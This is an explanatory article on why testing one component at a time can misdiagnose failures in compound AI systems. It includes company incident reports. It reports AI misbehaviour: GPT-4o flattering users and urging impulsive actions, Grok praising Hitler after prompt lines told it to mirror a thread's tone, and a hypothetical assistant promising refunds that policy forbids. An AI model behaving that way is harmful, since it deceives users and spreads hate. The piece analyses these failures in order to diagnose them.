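# When an AI failure has several causes at once: why testing one component at a time can mislead

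## How single swaps work and how an interaction defeats them

An AI assistant that a company offers its customers has several parts, most of which the company can change separately. The central part is a large language model, which its developer periodically replaces with a new version. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), a memory of notes from earlier conversations, a retrieval system that fetches documents relevant to the customer's question, and tools, which are functions the model can call to look up an order or make a payment. Engineers call this combination a compound AI system. Each part that someone can change separately is a component.

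When an AI system misbehaves, the usual way to find the component that needs repair is borrowed from ordinary debugging. You change one thing, run the system again, and see whether the fault goes away. This works well when a single component is at fault, but it can mislead badly when the failure depends on several at once, as in some incidents that AI companies have investigated.

*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing compound systems, defines a configuration as one choice of state for every component. Four components, each with an old and a new state, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. An investigator usually starts with the failing configuration and a reference configuration, normally the last one that worked, though people can disagree about which one that is.

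An ablation removes a component, or restores it to its reference state, to see whether the failure changes. A single swap is an ablation that changes exactly one component and holds the rest fixed. The investigator can restore one component of the failing system to its reference state to see whether the failure stops, or install one suspect component in the working system to see whether the failure appears. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) scores the parts of an agent's run in both ways, by removing a part from the full record and by introducing it as the run unfolds, and treats the two scores as complementary.

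Holding the rest fixed is difficult. Language models give different answers on different runs, so the investigator has to compare failure rates over many conversations. If a system fails 40% of the time, a rerun with nothing changed will succeed 60% of the time, so one success after a swap is very little evidence that the swap helped. With agents that work through many steps, the investigator also wants to resume a run from the middle, and the resumed run may not match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and resumed from them with a scripted policy in place of a model. Copies of the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24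 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and once they included it, all 24 matched. The departures never changed the final grade in this experiment, but nobody has measured their effect when a model replaces the scripted policy.

The result of a swap also depends on what the investigator puts in the component's place. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared several ways of intervening on one agent in a team, including removing it, changing its model and rewriting its prompt, and found that the agents' measured importance changed with the method. A finding that "the model made no difference" applies only to the comparison between the original model and its replacement.

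### A refund that policy forbids

Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant starts promising refunds that company policy forbids. Four things are new since it last behaved:

- a line in the system prompt urging it to settle complaints in one reply
- a new model version
- a memory note saying that someone promised this customer a refund
- an outdated policy page that the retrieval system has begun to return

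With all four in place, the assistant makes the forbidden promise in 40% of test conversations. In each of the other fifteen configurations, it does so in 1%. These numbers are made up, and a real system would be messier, but a mechanism is easy to imagine. The old page makes the refund look permissible, the note makes it look already agreed, the prompt line discourages checking, and the new model follows that line more literally than the old one did. If any one of these is missing, the assistant goes back to refusing. This is a joint failure, meaning one that needs two or more components to be in particular states together.

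The investigator restores the old model version, and the failure rate drops from 40% to 1%, a fall of 39 percentage points. Many investigations would stop here and blame the new model. Suppose she continues, putting the new model back and deleting the prompt line. The rate again falls by 39 points. She restores the line and deletes the memory note, with the same result, and gets 39 points again when she tests the policy page. The four effects add up to 156 points, but there are only 39 points to explain.

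Epidemiologists see the same arithmetic in real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* adds the shares of oesophageal cancer deaths that a global study assigned to five risk factors, from smoking (39.1%) to tobacco chewing (7.3%), and gets 115.8%.

The investigator's four measurements are all correct. Restoring any one component would stop the extra refunds, and a company that only wants them to stop can pick whichever is cheapest. But it would be a mistake to read the 39 points as the model's share of the blame, or as evidence that the other three components are fine. If the company rolls back only the model, the failure will return with the next model version that follows the prompt line literally.

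She gets the opposite answer when she starts from the working system. Installing the new model, the prompt line, the note or the page by itself leaves the rate at 1%. The four effects now add up to zero, so none of the components appears to cause the failure. Installing them in pairs, or even three at a time, would also leave the rate unchanged.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this pair of errors for a failure that occurs only when two steps of an agent's run both go wrong. When the other step is held bad, each step looks fully responsible, and the effects sum to about twice the total. When the other step is resampled, each looks irrelevant, and the effects sum to about zero. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) argues that if two components help only in combination, adding or removing components one at a time won't reveal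 it. That seems slightly too strong. Removing them one at a time does show that each component matters, and an investigator can compare the sum of the effects with the total gap for a warning that something is off, without running more tests. But no single removal shows that a component matters only in combination with the other.

### When either component is enough

Suppose that only the memory note and the policy page are new in a smaller system. The system has a redundant failure if either one alone raises the failure rate to 40% and having both leaves it at 40%.

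The investigator deletes the note, but the failure rate stays at 40% because the old page is still there. She puts the note back and restores the current page, and the rate stays at 40% because the note is still there. Neither component appears to contribute to the failures. In this case, swapping in the other direction works better, since installing either component in the working system raises the rate by 39 points. The two effects sum to 78 points, which overcounts again, but the test at least identifies both causes.

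Memory seems especially prone to this, since an agent can easily write the same false promise in three notes. *MeClear* (2026), on harmful memories in long-running agents, proves that if any one memory in a group of any size is enough to trigger the same harm, deleting a single memory changes nothing, so every memory in the group scores zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in teams where each agent has an identical clone that can do its work.

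So restoring components one at a time misses redundant failures, and installing them one at a time misses joint ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, reach this conclusion for swaps inside a neural network, where researchers copy internal signals from one run into another. They explain it with logic gates that describe the correct behaviour, so AND and OR switch places when we describe failures instead. If the correct behaviour needs both A AND B intact, damage to either one breaks it, and the failure is redundant. If either A OR B can sustain the behaviour, only damage to both breaks it, and the failure is joint.

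Running swaps in both directions is good advice, but it doesn't guarantee finding every cause. Suppose the refund promise needs the prompt line plus either the note or the page. Restoring the note in the failing system changes nothing, because the prompt line and the page still produce the promise. Installing the note in the working system also changes nothing, because the prompt line is missing. The same goes for the page. Both documents therefore look harmless in both tests, so the company blames only the prompt line, deletes it, and keeps two bad documents.

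### Helping in one setting and harming in another

A component's effect can also reverse when another component changes. Suppose the retailer tries an instruction telling the assistant to quote the policy page before answering any question about refunds. The instruction cuts forbidden promises from 5% to 1% when retrieval returns the current page, but raises them from 5% to 20% when retrieval returns the outdated page. A team that tested the instruction last month with the current page has valid evidence that it is safe, but only with that page.

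*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a real example. Adding a self-evaluation prompt to a tool-using agent lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 0.072 with an 8-billion-parameter model but raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The two changes are the same size by chance. Over ten repetitions, the loss on the small model averaged 0.040, and the gain on the large one comes from a single run.

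### Measuring an interaction

What these cases have in common is interaction: a component's effect on the failure rate depends on the state of another component. To measure it for two components, the investigator needs four failure rates. Write *p*₀₀ for the rate with neither component new, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ for the rates with only the first or only the second new, and *p*₁₁ for the rate with both. The first component's effect is *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀ when the second is old, and *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁ when the second is new. The interaction is the difference between those two differences:

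(*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) − (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀) = *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives this as the standard measure of interaction on an additive scale. It is zero when the first component has the same effect whatever the state of the second, positive when the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they have a smaller one. The table applies it to three systems in which the memory note and the policy page are new and the failure rate has risen from 1% to 40%.

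| | Neither new | Note only | Page only | Both new | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure (needs both) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 40 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +39 |
| Redundant failure (either is enough) | 1% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40 − 40 − 40 + 1 = −39 |
| Two separate faults | 1% | 21% | 20% | 40% | 40 − 21 − 20 + 1 = 0 |

For the instruction to quote the policy page, the sum is 20 − 1 − 5 + 5 = +19.

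The two directions of a single swap disagree because they measure different terms in the formula. Restoring the first component in the failing system measures *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁, while putting the failing system's version into the working system measures *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀. The difference between these two measurements is the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this for swaps inside language models, where the rest of the network is the second component. The same holds in the four-component refund case, where each component scores 39 in one direction and 0 in the other, so its interaction with the other three, taken as a block, is +39.

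The disagreement can be large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the parts of one small language model by importance on a name-identification task, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a grammar task whose paired inputs differed by a single word, the correlation was 0.996. They also prove that the interaction must be small when the swap changes little. By analogy, a one-word edit to a system prompt probably can't interact with other components as strongly as a new model version can, though their theorem applies only to components inside a network.

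Most interactions are milder than the one in the refund case. Lukassen and colleagues tested a question-answering system with a small and a large model, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Their best retrieval method raised the small model's average from 0.36 to 1.59 and the large model's from 1.13 to 1.78. The gain was 1.23 points for the small model and 0.65 for the large one, an interaction of −0.58. A team that tested retrieval on only one of these models and assumed the same gain for the other would be off by a factor of nearly two.

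Whether an interaction is positive or negative can depend on the scale used to measure it. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.50% for people with both. The interaction is positive in percentage points, at +2.99. It is negative in ratios, because both factors together multiply the risk by about 41, less than the 52 or so that comes from multiplying their separate effects. Percentage points suit an operator better because they correspond to the number of bad conversations. If a component helps in one setting and harms in another, it does so on both scales.

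A result of zero also doesn't rule out interactions. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, point out that a departure from zero shows that some interaction exists, but opposite interactions can cancel. In the system that needed the prompt line plus either document, the memory note's interaction with the rest is exactly zero because the note works jointly with the prompt line (+39) and duplicates the page (−39).

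### Two faults in the same week

Single swaps work well when two faults act independently. Suppose the memory note causes bad promises only to returning customers, and the outdated page causes them only to first-time buyers. The dashboard shows the same 40%, and the two changes shipped in the same week, but neither fault affects the other. Restoring the note removes 20 points and restoring the page removes 19, which together account for the 39 points that need explaining.

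She should still look at *which* conversations fail. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) calls two software faults independent when no failing test detects both. She can apply the same check by listing the conversations that fail with only the note installed and those that fail with only the page installed, then seeing whether the lists overlap. This can reveal an interaction even when the failure rates put it at zero. If half of the extra failures need both components and the other half need just one, no matter which, each component alone gives a 20.5% failure rate, both together give 40%, and the calculated interaction is zero. But the two lists would be largely the same. A finding of independence holds only for the conversations tested, since a larger set may include one in which both faults matter.

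Faults that strike at random also require an allowance for overlap. If each of two unrelated faults spoils 20% of conversations in a system that otherwise never fails, some conversations will suffer both. Howard and Webster's rule for independent causes is to add the two probabilities and subtract their product. That gives 36% rather than 40%, so the interaction is −4 points. This strictly meets the definition, because the second fault adds only 16 points once the first is there. But the shortfall arises only because a conversation can't fail twice, and *Discovering causal interactions using Bayesian network scoring and information gain* does not class such a case as an interaction. With two 2% faults, the shortfall is a negligible 0.04 points. An interaction of −4 points at high failure rates therefore gives an investigator no reason to think the components affect each other, though one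 of −39 points would.

Unrelated faults can still interfere with each other. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of debugging methods, cites experiments in which one fault hid the incorrect behaviour of another, and a study that found interference between faults in 80% of the programs it assessed. This could easily happen to the retailer. If the new model version also had a bug that made it refuse to answer most refund questions, the bad memory note would do almost no visible harm until someone fixed that bug.

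## Company investigations in which several changes were at work

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic published accounts of at least five failures involving more than one change. None of the accounts includes the four failure rates needed to measure an interaction between any two of the changes. But they describe what the engineers tested separately and what those tests missed, which is sometimes enough to distinguish an interaction from two separate faults that happened to occur at the same time.

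### The ChatGPT update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the chatbot told a user who was joking about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the plan had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

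OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments to training independently, then merge them into one model and evaluate it before launch. This update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have helped make the model sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

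This could produce a joint failure. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 4 points higher. The honest answer still leads by 6 points with one new signal and by 2 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and training pushes the model towards it. The scores add up, but the behaviour changes only when the third signal is added, so testing any one change alone would reveal nothing wrong.

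It is unclear whether this happened. The changes looked beneficial on the tests OpenAI ran, but it had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. Each change may have made the model slightly more sycophantic by itself without anyone measuring it, in which case the April model's sycophancy was just the sum of several small increases, with no interaction. To tell these possibilities apart, OpenAI would have had to train and score models with every combination of the changes (eight models for three changes). It has published no such test.

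OpenAI tested the merged model as well as the individual changes, so testing one change at a time was not the only reason it missed the failure. The merged model did well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that this version, which staff called HH, stood out among several finalists. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone checked HH informally and said it felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Testing every combination of changes on the same measures would presumably have favoured HH too.

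User complaints led OpenAI to act within a weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published no measurement of how much the prompt change helped. The rollback removed every change in the update at once, so it could stop the extra flattery but could not show which change had caused it.

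*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, gave a single cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI explained that several changes had combined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who analyzed HH also found one cause, the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. These explanations can all be true, because when several causes jointly produce a failure, the first one that investigators remove can look like the only one.

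OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, but GG was already sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. An investigator who compared HH only with GG would have treated GG's level of sycophancy as normal.

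OpenAI saw cases in which user memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave five models memory profiles based on those conversations. The profiles increased over-agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

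Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a more general effect when they tested three commercial memory systems with five newer models. Every model became more sycophantic with a memory system than with the full earlier conversation. The effect varied a lot by subject. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned 5.7% of its initially correct answers for the user's mistaken view when it could see the full conversation, and 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0. On science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that condenses a conversation into notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. Neither team tested GPT-4o, so memory's contribution in April 2025 is still unknown.

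### Grok and the retired instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that feeds into the chatbot, which restored a set of retired instructions. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI shut down Grok's replies.

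xAI's engineers then ran what their statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, called "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions. They named three lines as responsible:

- one telling Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct
- one telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
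- one telling it to reply like a human and keep things engaging

The company removed the retired code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

xAI attributed the harm to these lines combined with the posts in the thread. An instruction to match a thread's tone is harmless if the thread is about gardening, but xAI found that in a thread full of hate speech, it led Grok to go along with the earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. That would be an interaction between the prompt and the text fed to the model. It's plausible, but xAI published no failure rates with and without hostile posts. Engadget also notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which are harder to attribute to the thread.

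How the three lines interacted is less clear, because xAI didn't disclose whether it removed them one at a time or together. If it removed them one at a time and failures became less frequent each time, the lines may have depended on one another, or each may have contributed separately. *TIME*'s report, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025), lists further commands in the update, including one to be extremely sceptical and one not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. These may have played no part in the failures, or their effect may have gone undetected because they duplicated the line about political correctness.

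xAI made other changes to Grok that week. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to an update over the preceding weekend, and on 8 July xAI removed a separate line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's published prompt.

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If this means that nobody changed the model that night, the timing supports it, and the ablations show that the three lines mattered. If it means that the model contributed nothing, the ablations can't support it, because every run used the same model.

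Suppose Grok's model writes hateful replies to 5% of a set of hostile threads when its prompt includes the three lines, and to none when it doesn't. If xAI gave the same lines and threads to a different model, that model might also write hateful replies to 5% of the threads, which would suggest that the choice between the two models makes no difference. Or it might write none, in which case the failure needs both the lines and something about Grok's model. The original ablation would give the same result in both cases, so xAI would have to test the second model to tell them apart. It has published no such comparison.

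The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, blamed the latest version of the model. Experts told PolitiFact that Grok's training and the material it aggregates had both probably played a role, and one of them pointed out that xAI had trained it partly on posts from X. These outsiders had no experimental evidence either. xAI's own records may hold useful evidence, since the word "deprecated" suggests that Grok had run on these instructions before. If it had done so without praising Hitler, something else must have changed, whether the model, the threads or another part of the prompt. xAI changed the prompt to address a separate fault in Grok 4 later that month, but it also promised a fix to the underlying model, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

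### Three bugs in Claude's servers

By contrast, the faults Anthropic investigated in the late summer of 2025 seem to have been separate. Users of its Claude models had complained of erratic quality for several weeks, and engineers eventually found three bugs. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

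InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), calls the bugs unrelated, and the distinct symptoms and separate fixes support this.

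But two of the three bugs did most of their damage only after a second change. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, explains that the routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it appeared on 5 August. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load across servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. It seems safe to assume that the load change would have misrouted nothing without the bug. If so, the interaction at the peak is 16 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = +15.2 percentage points. Of the five investigations, this one comes closest to measuring an interaction.

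The compiler bug had a similar history. In December 2024, engineers had written a workaround for a different symptom, and it accidentally hid the bug. They removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Anthropic's three faults were separate, but two of them each involved a pair of changes that did little or no harm on their own.

### Codex and the missing large cause

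Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began complaining more around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI assigned a small team to spend a week coming up with possible causes and checking them one by one. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, so that fewer things could differ between users.

In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) attributed complaints about Codex to "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and several smaller problems, not to any large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long session to save space, which happened in a growing share of sessions. A bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also separately evaluated web search and two months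 of prompt changes, and found neither responsible.

These clearances apply to the conditions the evaluations tested. The team noticed that users were attaching more tools to Codex over time, and it recommended simple setups and short conversations. A prompt change that did harm only in long sessions with many tools could have passed the evaluations. Nobody has shown that such a change existed, and many small separate faults would explain the complaints just as well. But the investigation did miss at least one fault that depended on particular conditions. In January 2026, John Zachary Fitch reported a regression, present since a 1 October 2025 release of Codex, that appeared only in release builds and in certain user environments.

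### Claude Code and the length limit

In March 2026, Anthropic began receiving complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. The company's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Where it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions that kept the default |
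| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two overlapped, for 12 days, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. The length limit arrived six days after the fix for the reasoning bug. The three therefore look like separate faults, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether the first two interacted. A session that did less reasoning and then lost what it had done might have got worse by more than the two effects added together.

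The reasoning bug was the hardest to find. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session, to save the user time and money. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug difficult to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anyone who tested the faulty code in those sessions could easily have concluded that it was not the cause. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

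Meanwhile, engineers were checking other possible causes. In April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, ruled out the lower effort setting as the cause of one user's problems because the logs showed high effort on every request. His reasoning was sound and required no swap. He then suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, since the turns with invented facts had no reasoning in them. That feature isn't among the three causes in the postmortem.

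The length limit is the change most relevant to testing one component at a time. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to be wordy, so engineers added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no regressions. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and deleted lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers removed it immediately.

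Anthropic reports that the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The case gives some support to both critics and defenders of single swaps, because the limit passed weeks of tests but deleting it alone revealed the harm. The deletion didn't identify the other lines involved, and Anthropic hasn't named them or published a score for the length limit without them.

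The evaluations had changed too, which weakens the case for an interaction. InfoQ concludes that the earlier tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. If so, the limit may have been harmful all along, whatever else was in the prompt. Anthropic could check this by running the broader evaluations on the old prompt with and without the limit.

InfoQ also describes a user who claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a workaround that improved the results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five kinds of mistake at once, so the improvement can't show that the length limit caused any particular one.

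The drop was the same on both Opus models, so there is no sign that the limit's effect depended on which one was running, even though Anthropic wrote the limit with the newer one in mind. That result may not carry over to later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic shortened the prompt because its Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions and examples. Anthropic now plans to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and to keep deleting lines one at a time to see what each one does.

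## The case for changing one component at a time

In a 1926 article quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the agricultural scientist E. J. Russell advised experimenters to ask nature only one question at a time. Statisticians came to think this was bad advice. A 1994 textbook suggested that the century's advances in experimentation amounted to the "final demise" of one-at-a-time testing, and Frey, in *Design of Experiments*, presents this as the majority view. Yet Anthropic found the harmful length limit in Claude Code's prompt by deleting one line at a time, and plans to keep doing so.

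The best argument for the method is that an investigator usually needs a change that stops the failure, and one successful restoration gives her that even when several components caused the failure together. In the refund case, restoring any one of the four components would work. Rolling back all four would also work, but the retailer would lose whatever the new model does better. If she replaces only the outdated policy page, the forbidden promises stop today and the retailer keeps its other three changes.

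Single swaps also require few tests. For *k* components, there are *k* + 1 configurations to test, which are the failing one and one with each component restored on its own. Testing every combination requires 2 to the power *k*. That is 5 configurations against 16 for four components, 11 against 1,024 for ten, and 31 against more than a billion for a thirty-line system prompt if each line counts as a component.

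Comparing single swaps only with testing every combination is a little unfair, because a fractional factorial design tests a planned selection of the combinations, and the smallest such designs need about as few runs as single swaps do. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) gives an example with seven two-state factors, where both methods take eight runs. The fractional design estimates each factor's effect with a quarter of the variance that single swaps give, because it tests each state of each factor four times. The number of runs is therefore a good reason not to test every combination, but a poor reason to choose single swaps over a well-chosen fraction.

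Changing one component at a time has an advantage when something is wrong with the test itself. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, asked 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, to tune a simulated catapult. They had secretly swapped the masses of its aluminium and magnesium arms. Of the 27 engineers who changed one setting at a time, 14 identified the faulty setting when questioned afterwards, compared with one of the 27 who used a fractional design. Any two runs of that design differed in four of the seven settings, so an engineer who wanted to check a result against intuition had to guess the effect of each of the four changes and add them up.

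Someone investigating an AI system could make a similar mistake, such as loading the wrong policy page in every test. But the advantage is probably smaller with AI systems, because engineers have good intuitions about catapults, while few people can predict what a line in a system prompt will do.

### Keeping each change that helps

An investigator can improve on plain single swaps by keeping each change that helps before she tests the next. Frey and colleagues illustrate this adaptive version with made-up scores for a system with seven factors, where higher is better. The starting score is 6.5. Changing the first factor raises it to 7.5, so she keeps that change. Changing the second gives 6.7 and changing the third gives 6.9, and she undoes each change because the score is below 7.5. Changing the fourth gives 10.1, so she keeps that change. Changing the last three, one at a time, gives 9.8,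 10.0 and 9.9, so she undoes each one and finishes at 10.1 after eight runs.

Frey and colleagues simulated the adaptive method and a small fractional design on 66 measured outcomes from 27 published engineering experiments that covered every combination. They gave both methods the same number of runs and varied the amount of random noise. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on average, with the adaptive method first. A noise level of 1 means that random error is as large as the variation the factors cause.

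| Share of variation due to interactions | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 92% | 69% / 75% |
| 10–25% | 96% / 90% | 83% / 84% | 64% / 70% |
| 25–50% | 86% / 67% | 72% / 64% | 56% / 50% |
| Over 50% | 80% / 39% | 70% / 35% | 59% / 35% |

The adaptive method did better when noise was low or interactions were strong, and worse when noise was high and interactions were modest. *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement* proves a similar result for a mathematical model.

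This is surprising because interactions are a standard reason to avoid one-at-a-time tests. One of the 27 experiments, on a process for spraying coatings, suggests an explanation. Averaged over all combinations, four detonations a second left the coating more porous than two did (6.3% against 4.7%), so a method that relies on averages would choose two. But with the best choice of the other three settings, four detonations gave 1.02% and two gave 2.13%. Without noise, the fractional design always ended at 2.13% or 2.17%. The adaptive method tested the detonation rate alongside the settings it had already kept, and its final porosity averaged 1.5%.

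In 1973, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel proposed limiting one-at-a-time plans to effects at least four times the size of the random error. Frey and colleagues found no earlier test of this rule, but their own threshold for low noise, a quarter of the factor effects, is close to it. Their results suggest that Daniel was too strict about systems with strong interactions, at least when the aim is improvement.

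A tester can reduce the noise by running more conversations. With 100 conversations per configuration and a true failure rate of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Daniel's rule then requires an effect of about 20 points, and the 39-point drop in the refund case is well above that. For a 3-point effect to meet the rule in a system that fails half the time, the tester would need about 4,400 conversations per configuration.

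These results concern how good the final settings are, and Frey and colleagues caution against applying the numbers to more than six factors. An investigator can reach good settings and still misdiagnose the failure. In the refund case, the adaptive investigator blames whichever component she restores first. If she starts with the model, the rate falls to 1% and she keeps the old model. Restoring the prompt line, the note or the page then makes no difference, so they look harmless. If she had started with the note, she would have blamed the note and concluded that the new model was harmless.

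Redundant failures are worse for her. When either the note or the page is enough to cause the failure, restoring only one doesn't help, so she undoes each restoration and ends up with a system that still fails 40% of the time.

A variant that Savoie and Frey call a strict one-at-a-time plan avoids this because the experimenter keeps every change, whether or not it helps. Once she has restored the note and then the page, the rate falls to 1%. The plan must eventually reach a working system because its last step is the reference configuration. But she would still credit the whole improvement to the page, or to the note if she had restored the page first. Shah handles this dependence on order in agent runs with Shapley values, which average a component's effect over the possible orders.

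### The decisive error in an agent's run

Researchers who study AI agents use the logic of the single swap to define a cause. They change a step in one failed run instead of a component, which is what the retailer's investigator changes. The run might come from a team of agents in which one searches the web, another does a calculation and a third writes the answer.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's mistake at a given step decisive if correcting that step would turn the failed run into a successful one. If several mistakes qualify, they treat the earliest as the cause.

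Zhang and colleagues' definition keeps the steps before the correction fixed but adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". This matters for redundant failures, where any one of several mistakes would be enough to make the answer wrong. Suppose one agent misreads a price at step 3 and another makes an unrelated arithmetic error at step 8. If only the price were corrected, the answer would still be wrong. The definition also corrects the arithmetic, so step 3 counts as decisive. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also chooses the earliest step whose correction can make the run succeed, but it has the model regenerate the later steps, so the arithmetic error may or may not recur.

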